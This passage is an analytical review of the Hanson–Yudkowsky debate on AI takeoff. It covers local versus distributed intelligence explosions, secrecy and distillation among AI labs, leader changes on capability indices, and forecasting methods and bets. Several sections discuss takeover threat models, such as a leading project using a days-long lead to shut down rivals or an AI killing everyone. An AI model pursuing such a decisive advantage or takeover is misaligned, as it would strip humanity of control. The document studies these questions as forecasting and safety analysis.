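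His answer is that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import discoveries that other countries had already made. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell ever further behind hominids because none of the hominids' new genes reached them. He then describes two extremes that an intelligence explosion might resemble.

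| | Extremely local | Extremely distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | so different that relearning a skill is cheaper than trading it | similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Discoveries | leading projects keep most of them secret | projects publish or sell nearly all of them |
| Leading projects | few | very many |
| Source of progress | a basic breakthrough that only one project has | the rest of the economy and published research |
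| Very large AIs | stay one coherent agent | split into parts with their own goals |
| Leads | a late surge turns a few days into a gulf | stay small, and laggards catch up |
| Outcome | one dominant power | much trade, no global coordination |

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" describes a local scenario in which the leading project is only seven days ahead of a competitor. The leader improves so quickly at the end that this lead is enough to let it shut down any rival. Some features of this scenario could also occur alongside features of one in which many projects advance together. For example, a few secretive projects could all use the same design, which is roughly the situation in 2026.

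### Hanson's case for many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their posts, opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to develop tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

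Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to get ahead by using tools to build better tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

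Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger if advantage is cumulative, so that each win helps with the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy from each other or own shares in each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added differences in design and how quickly a project's output becomes its own input. He said he paid most attention to these two and to cumulative advantage. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

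Hanson's later writing focuses on whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it arrives in a few big steps. He argues that in most fields, most of the value comes from many small innovations. In 2018 he proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. If it is, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they wouldn't. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would also like to see examples of single innovations that greatly improved performance.

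Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go in 2017 without human games, was an example of a single large advance. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that one large step shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such steps occur. Such a step also produces a lasting lead only if its owner can keep it secret. DeepMind published the method, and within about seven months Facebook had released its own superhuman program built on the same ideas, free for anyone to use.

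### One design, and a way to trade skills

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AIs that had each learned what an apple is would store the idea in different internal languages, so they couldn't easily exchange it. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many different designs and then converge, and that those who work alone on unusual designs lose to groups that share standards.

The designs did converge, and nearly all leading language models are transformers. Companies also copy the details. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely follows a design published by DeepSeek, another Chinese company. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to that than he expected, although he was right that an AI would need to inherit much of what people already know.

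As Yudkowsky expected, nobody can take a skill out of one company's model and insert it into another's. However, one model can learn from text that another writes, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported trying two ways of teaching mathematics to a mid-sized model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on a contest for strong American high-school students after practising by trial and error, and 72.6% after training on solutions written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) treats relearning from a data set as an alternative to trading knowledge between AIs, but in this case the data set carried the knowledge from one model to the other.

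Distillation also works without the owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and nobody knows how much those exchanges improved the other models. But a company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers will find it hard to stop a competitor from collecting some of them.

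### How long a secret lasts

The local extreme requires secrecy, and the leading American companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or hardware, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it didn't publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. This was close to the unshared breakthrough that Yudkowsky had in mind, but OpenAI had it to itself for only about four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts that DeepSeek then released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, and published how it had trained it. R1 did not fully catch up on that author's tests,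 but it arrived sooner than the first open model to match GPT-4, which took more than a year.

Protein structure prediction is another useful case because Yudkowsky uses it to describe the distributed extreme, in which nobody can solve 90% of the problem before somebody else can solve 88%. AlphaFold 2 did not fit that description in 2020, when it won the field's prediction contest by a wide margin. But less than eight months after DeepMind outlined its approach, a university group in Seattle had built a program that came close to matching it.

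Employees also take secrets with them when they leave. California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2025, after a disappointing release, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, and the following April its Muse Spark model scored close to its rivals' models. Meta also has enormous computing resources, so it's unclear how much the new staff's knowledge contributed to the recovery.

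Google has even bought shares in a competitor, an idea Hanson raised. Court filings in 2025 showed that it owned about 14% of Anthropic. The stake came without voting rights, so it would let Google share in Anthropic's profits but not restrain the company.

### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

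This counts changes in the leading model, so it includes cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia, a website that follows Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies, though not over exactly the same period. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, seven weeks of progress adds about two points, which is less than the margin of error on most scores. Some changes of leader may therefore be noise, but noise could only change the leader if the companies were very close.

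The same rate turns differences in score into time. The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Company | Best model with a score | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6 |

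Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Epoch found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. That method counts an open model as having caught up when the scores are close. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months, which agrees with the table. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

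Epoch AI warns that the true gap is probably larger, because open models do worse on private tests that their makers couldn't prepare for. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can handle many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, which they say was never true of R1.

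### Few can lead, but more can follow

Very few projects can afford to lead. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. In this respect, the world seems to favor a local intelligence explosion, in which one project pulls far ahead of the rest, but the likely starting point differs from the one pictured in 2008. Hanson then described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI growing from something so small that nobody notices it, while today's leaders are among the most closely watched companies in the world.

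Following takes much less computation than leading. Epoch's figures suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, with little more than 1% of the computation that xAI had used six and a half months earlier for Grok 4, which has nearly the same score. Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. The pattern is the same as in Yudkowsky's example of China and Australia. A follower knows which methods work, and may be able to learn from a leader's outputs.

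### Models that stay inside

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but companies sometimes keep a better one to themselves. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, and OpenAI announced o3 four months before developers could use it. In 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix security flaws before the public release. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of that October came from a model it hadn't released.

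Public leads are around seven weeks, so delays of this length could hide one or more changes of leader. The true leads aren't necessarily longer, since every company has unreleased models and only the difference between companies' delays matters. The delays have a larger effect on copying, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query. Customers also can't use an unreleased model to speed up their own research.

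Yudkowsky expected that in the distributed case, AIs would sell most discoveries, just as Stephen King sells a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself. AI companies still earn their money by selling access to their models. But once a model can do most AI research, its owner may gain more by using it internally. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly concludes that if projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI and a single winner is unlikely, but if they keep their algorithms secret, the leader's advantage can compound.

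Even in that model, the AI depends on the outside economy, because it can design its own software but has to buy hardware. If software and hardware matter equally, it does best by spending half its effort on its own software and half on earning money for chips.

### Would automated research widen the gaps?

Yudkowsky argues that large enough returns make a takeoff local almost regardless of the other conditions on the list. Suppose that a simple trick gave whoever found it superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds later. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the five-second scenario, but he leans towards a local takeoff mainly because he expects large returns. The success of open-source chess programs persuaded him that the distributed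 case was "not completely unthinkable".

The argument is sound, and it means the importance of a two-month lead today depends on how the lead compares with the length of the takeoff. The economists' equation gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose machines do all the research at two companies that share nothing, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. In one version, the leader has a three-month head start and both companies have the same number of chips. In the other, they start level, but the leader has twice as many chips. The exponents λ and β are the same as before, both 0.6 when r = 1.

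| How many times better the leader's software is | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month head start, at the beginning | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Three-month head start, after the leader has improved a thousandfold | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Twice the chips, after the leader has improved a thousandfold | 19 | 11 | 5 |

The head start matters little. Even with r at 1.2, the leader's software must improve about a billionfold before it is ten times better than its rival's. Extra chips matter much more because they speed up every round. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that if hardware advantages are large compared with differences in researchers' ability, people who want a responsible project to win should care more about its access to computers. These figures support his point, although they don't account for experiments, which also need chips.

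The result reverses if the takeoff is short. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six days, the leader would finish its takeoff within its three-month head start.

Copying narrows the gap between projects only if it keeps pace with the leader's progress. Suppose rivals can always match what the leader had four months ago. If software becomes twice as good every six months, the leader's is 1.6 times better than theirs. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 16 times better, and if it doubles every week, more than a hundred thousand times. As a mild example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 51 on one index in June 2026, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60.

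Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a related argument about nations in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). A country that stays a fixed number of years ahead keeps the same proportional lead if growth is exponential, but its lead keeps widening if growth is faster than exponential. He therefore thinks a leading country could dominate the world economy without conquering anyone. His argument is about whole economies, and I know of no comparably detailed model of competing AI companies that includes distillation, departing staff and rented models.

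Hanson comes closest to answering this in his reply about cumulative advantage. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as also expecting an economy that eventually doubles every few months, but he expects the growth to be spread across the world because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the whole economy. Automation can also help the laggards. A company that is four months behind in models is only about four months behind in automated researchers, and those researchers can work on copying the leader. Yudkowsky replies that if Hanson is wrong, people may find out too late for it to matter.

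The evidence since 2024 favours Hanson on designs, copying and the size of leads, and Yudkowsky on secrecy and the number of leading projects. Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag has risen only from three months to four while machines have taken on more of the research, and such a small change could have other causes. With r near 1 and copying as fast as it is now, several companies should stay within reach of each other unless one gets far more chips or stops selling its best models. Nobody has been able to test the remaining condition, a late surge.

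A distributed takeoff might still leave people out. Yudkowsky points out that new cognitive algorithms can't be installed in human brains. He compares humanity to a country that bars foreign investment and can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours grow rich. In a local takeoff, the outcome depends entirely on whether the leading project has given its AI the right goals. In a distributed one, a single friendly AI among a million cooperating AIs might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which he considers quite a lot. But somebody would still have to learn how to build that friendly AI before the takeoff began.

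## How likely and how soon: the forecasts and the methods behind them

The time left to learn this depends on when human-level AI arrives and how quickly it improves after that. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave no date for its arrival. They reviewed the usual methods of predicting AI and found them all weak, so they rejected 90% confidence that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive this century.

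"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" bases its distrust of expert forecasts partly on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and found that they did little better than chance. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gives more grounds for distrust. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked about every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116. A year earlier, the answer to the first question had been 2060.

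### A coin tossed once a year

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon offer a very simple model in which someone tosses a coin every year, with an unknown chance of heads, and AI arrives the first time it lands heads. By 2012, 56 years had passed since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI research its name, and every toss had come up tails. If the yearly chance of heads is p, the probability of 56 tails in a row is (1 − p)^56.

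| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 tails | Belief in this coin in 2012 | Chance of AI by 2100 with this coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 57% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 64% | 0.01% |

The footnote gives only the first two columns. The other two assume equal confidence in the three coins in 1956. The run of tails nearly rules out the 10% coin but does little to distinguish between the other two, even though one implies a wait of about a century and the other a wait of a million years. Averaging the last column, weighted by the third, gives a 21% chance of AI by 2100.

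That 21% depends heavily on the initial assumption about the yearly chance. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for attempts at an intelligence explosion, initially treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely, and it gives 61%. If the count of years begins in 2008, the year of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the same rule gives 95%, the kind of confidence that Muehlhauser and Salamon call misguided.

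The model also leaves out all evidence except the failures so far. In 2026, after 70 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AI by 2100 at 51%, so the estimate has fallen by ten percentage points during the years of the field's fastest progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon meant the coin only as a starting point, which people should then adjust for other evidence.

### Brakes and accelerators

As that other evidence, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists factors that could slow or speed up progress in AI. Progress could slow if Moore's law ends, easy discoveries run out, society collapses or people are unwilling to build AI. Factors that could speed it up include better hardware and algorithms, neuroscience, huge data sets, commercial incentives and the race to be first.

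The entry on data has held up especially well. Muehlhauser and Salamon noticed that the largest gains in speech recognition and translation had come from enormous collections of human transcripts and translations. Language models took this much further. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3.1 on fifty times as many four years later. But a shortage of data could slow progress. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only 20 times what Llama 3.1 used, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check is a partial way around this limit.

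Muehlhauser and Salamon expected commercial pressure to build as programs matched people at more and more jobs. Investors moved sooner than that, with Microsoft putting $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when the company had hardly anything to sell.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" was also right about racing. Emails released in court show Sam Altman suggesting in 2015 that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This led to OpenAI, so worry about who would win the race added another competitor. Unwillingness to build AI has had much less effect than competition. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the companies carried on. Companies have paused since then, but so far only for weeks.

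### The predictable route

Muehlhauser and Salamon also cited whole brain emulation as a reason not to rule out AI this century. They thought its arrival might be easier to predict than other AI, because it seemed to need better versions of existing tools (microscopes, image analysis, models of neurons, faster computers) but no new theory of intelligence.

Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published one for an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In mammals, the largest detailed maps cover about a cubic millimetre. One of these, from a human brain, takes up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mapped sample.

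The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years between the worm and the fly. Mapping a human brain would take another 19 doublings, which at that rate would last until about 2107. This calculation shows how much mapping remains, but it is no better as a forecast than the coin, because two data points are too few to establish a trend and mapping has become much faster lately.

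A wiring map also leaves out how strongly neurons affect each other and how they change with experience, so it is not an emulation. In forty years, nobody has turned the worm's wiring diagram into a convincing copy of the worm. Work has gone better on the fly, where Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the brain using its wiring and very simple model neurons. The simulation correctly predicted which neurons trigger feeding movements.

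So brain emulation may well be the more predictable route, but it has turned out to be slower. This counts against Hanson's view more than Muehlhauser and Salamon's, which allowed for both routes. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's scenario of an economy of emulated people less relevant than it was in 2008.

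### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's method, which doesn't depend on brain emulation, is to ask what happened in similar cases. Psychologists call this the outside view. He thinks it is safer than imagining the future in detail, because people who do that underestimate how quickly their errors accumulate. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they remember when they finished last year than if they plan the trips in their heads, and planning in more detail makes their estimates worse.

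Hanson's similar cases are the rare occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. In 2008 he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he explained such changes as "storms" in which tools improve one another. Most storms soon run out, and he thought no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change world economic growth.

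According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, the growth rate of total output jumped about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. The industrial economy has now gone through roughly as many doublings as the farming economy did, so another jump might come this century. Hanson guessed that it would be about as large as the last two. He wrote that the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, would then double in a week to a month.

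His arithmetic is off. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Doubling in a week would require a nearly 800-fold jump. An earlier paper of his, which Yudkowsky cites, gives a range of a month to a year. Any of these doubling times would be astonishing, so the error matters little to the main point, but it is a reminder that the range rests on little data.

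### Why a trend might not survive

Yudkowsky's reply relies on the Lucas critique. In the 1960s economists had observed that inflation was high when unemployment was low, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a central bank could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But employers and workers had formed their habits while the bank was holding inflation down. Once it stopped, they came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship no longer held. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that predicting the effect of a new policy requires modeling what people want and can do, because an observed pattern may depend on the old policy.

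Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. Researchers whose brains run at a constant speed produced that trend, so it need not continue if faster minds do the research. In his extreme case, a mind thinks a million times as fast as ours and does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He thinks it would be strange if such minds still took 18 months of our time to double the speed of their chips. In *The Weak Inside View*, an earlier essay from the 2008 debate, he mocks a forecast that simply extends the graph, so that chips are only a hundred times faster ten years after superintelligent machines arrive.

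Yudkowsky has two further complaints about the outside view. First, everyone picks a different set of similar cases, and he sees no way to settle who is right. Hanson picks economic transitions, Kurzweil picks Moore's law, and one online commenter picked "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never yet come true. Second, he thinks a doubling time of a month to a year is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. He admits that this argument amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either", and that arguments of that form are suspect.

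Hanson's side can answer the Lucas critique well by pointing out that underlying causes are easy to invent. Nobody has measured the "difficulty" or "knowledge" in Yudkowsky's explanation, whereas anybody can count the transistors on a chip. Hanson's rule is to apply ideas to the distant future only if they have already proved useful on something familiar. A reply under Yudkowsky's 2010 essay *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* must be Hanson's, judging from its content. In it he protests that he had offered far more than a projection from past jumps, and says that the two views lie on a continuum and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are.

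The Lucas critique also applies to Yudkowsky's own evidence. His case for large returns rests on hominid evolution, in which brains improved through blind mutation over millions of years. Going from blind mutation to an AI that edits its own code is at least as big a change as the change in researchers he warns Kurzweil about.

### Which method has predicted better?

The growth modes are untested, because the world economy still grows by about 3% a year. But Hanson has made other forecasts from past rates. In 2012 he asked a few experienced researchers at an AI conference how far their field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. He later asked people in other parts of AI, collecting about a dozen answers in all. They typically said 5–10% of the way and had noticed no acceleration, so at that pace the full distance would take two to four centuries. Language models make that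 forecast look much too slow. It failed because the methods changed, as Yudkowsky warned could happen.

Yudkowsky didn't predict the new methods either, and he had made fun of people who graphed computing power, which turned out to explain a large part of AI's later progress. The best short-term forecasts since 2013 have come from extrapolating recent measurements of AI itself. For example, METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table projects that rate forward from GPT-4 and compares the results with METR's measurements.

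| Model | Released | At one doubling every 7 months | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 hour | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.9 hours | about 12 hours |

The line was fairly accurate for two years, but then it was too low by a factor of six. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but the trend still steepened. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR can no longer say much about the newest models because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

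The trend began to steepen in 2024, when companies started training models to reason at length and people still did nearly all the research. That was a change of method, like many before it, so it isn't evidence for the effect Yudkowsky predicted, which needs machines to do the research. The evidence for that effect starts only in late 2025, with the acceleration at Anthropic that METR staff attributed mostly to AI. It seems that extrapolation has worked better over a year or two, that the Lucas critique explains why it then stopped working, and that neither has produced a good forecast for decades ahead.

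### A "slow" takeoff that isn't slow

People struggled to debate whether takeoff would be fast or slow because they meant different things by those terms. In Bostrom's book, as AI Impacts notes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. In 2018 Christiano suggested a definition that anyone could check, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

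Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as today. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He chose the test because he thought the real disagreement was about what happens before powerful AI. It's usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and he expected a worse version of powerful AI to have nearly as large an effect. He therefore thought the world would already be changing wildly when powerful AI arrived. He counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

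Yudkowsky thought the test did not capture his view at all. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody, with no years of 30% or 300% in between. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but nobody could settle that prediction in his favor, because everyone would be dead if he was right.

In 2023 Christiano proposed an earlier test. He supposed that believers in a fast takeoff expect general AI to be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when takeoff begins, and consider every tenfold step in that range equally likely. Each step that passes without a takeoff is evidence against their view. When revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six steps have passed, and the odds of a slow takeoff rise by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four have passed and the factor is 3. Press reports in August 2026 put Anthropic's revenue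 at over $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, so together they have passed $100 billion. Someone who began with even odds would now give a fast takeoff a 25% chance.

A critic replied that expecting a fast takeoff implies nothing about sales of current software. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and that large revenues are evidence against that expectation. He seems right that they are some evidence, but how strong it is depends on the $10 trillion ceiling, which he picked himself.

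### The mathematics bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time looking for a disagreement that would be settled soon. The one good question they found was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano ended up at 8%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

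In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where Christiano had written down the terms, he accepted the result.

Neither of them looks bad compared with other forecasters. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%.

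Christiano's second prediction also held, thanks to a rule he had written in advance. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which is normally the hardest. But under that rule, problem 3 would count instead if it was about combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra. Both were true that year, and the system failed on problem 3. In 2025 both companies' models failed on problem 6.

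Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%, which earns him one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first suggested that observers should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if Yudkowsky won. He later agreed with a commenter that this was too much, given that each side had put only a few hours' thought into the question. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

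Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on smooth scaling. Together with his 8% forecast for a medal, this implies that he thought a medal had about a 13% chance in worlds headed for a hard takeoff and a 6% chance in the others. But he warned that few people had worked on theorem proving, so a jump there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. The medals also came from language models that reasoned at length, and the same kind of training was improving their programming at the time. When the bet was settled, one reader admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

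### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts of a rapid takeoff usually cover both when machines will take over AI research and how fast AI will improve after that. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy concentrated on the speed. He guessed that going from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform all of them would require about 10,000 times as much effective computation in the largest training run, and simulated how long investment and partial automation would take to supply it. The median time was three years. His later 60% estimate with Houlden is also about speed, since it assumes that machines already do all the research.

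The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to forecast both parts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, has AI fully automating coding in 2027 and reaching superintelligence within about a year. The group's new model, published that December, put full automation of coding several years later than 2027. In an April 2026 update, the group estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Its dates depend heavily on how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a programmer, which no one has been able to measure.

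In September 2026 a paper by 22 researchers reported that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. METR's figures give a rough check. Three months of work is about 500 hours, five doublings above the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. AI would reach 500 hours in late 2027 with four-month doublings, or in early 2029 with the old seven-month doublings. This assumes that completing half of such projects is good enough, and that the trend continues well beyond the task lengths METR can now test.

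The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To qualify, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all of AI research but not every other job would not qualify, so the panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's could both be right. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, as the olympiad forecasts did.

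The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

Muehlhauser, Salamon and Yudkowsky have mostly avoided giving dates. In a 2013 article for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody could be 70% confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. He now directs grants for AI governance, and in 2023 he suggested policies that would be useful whether AI takes five years or thirty, such as licences for the most advanced models and a way to track the most powerful chips. Yudkowsky is far more certain about the outcome than he was in 2013. His book with Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they write that nobody can predict the timing, just as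 anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.
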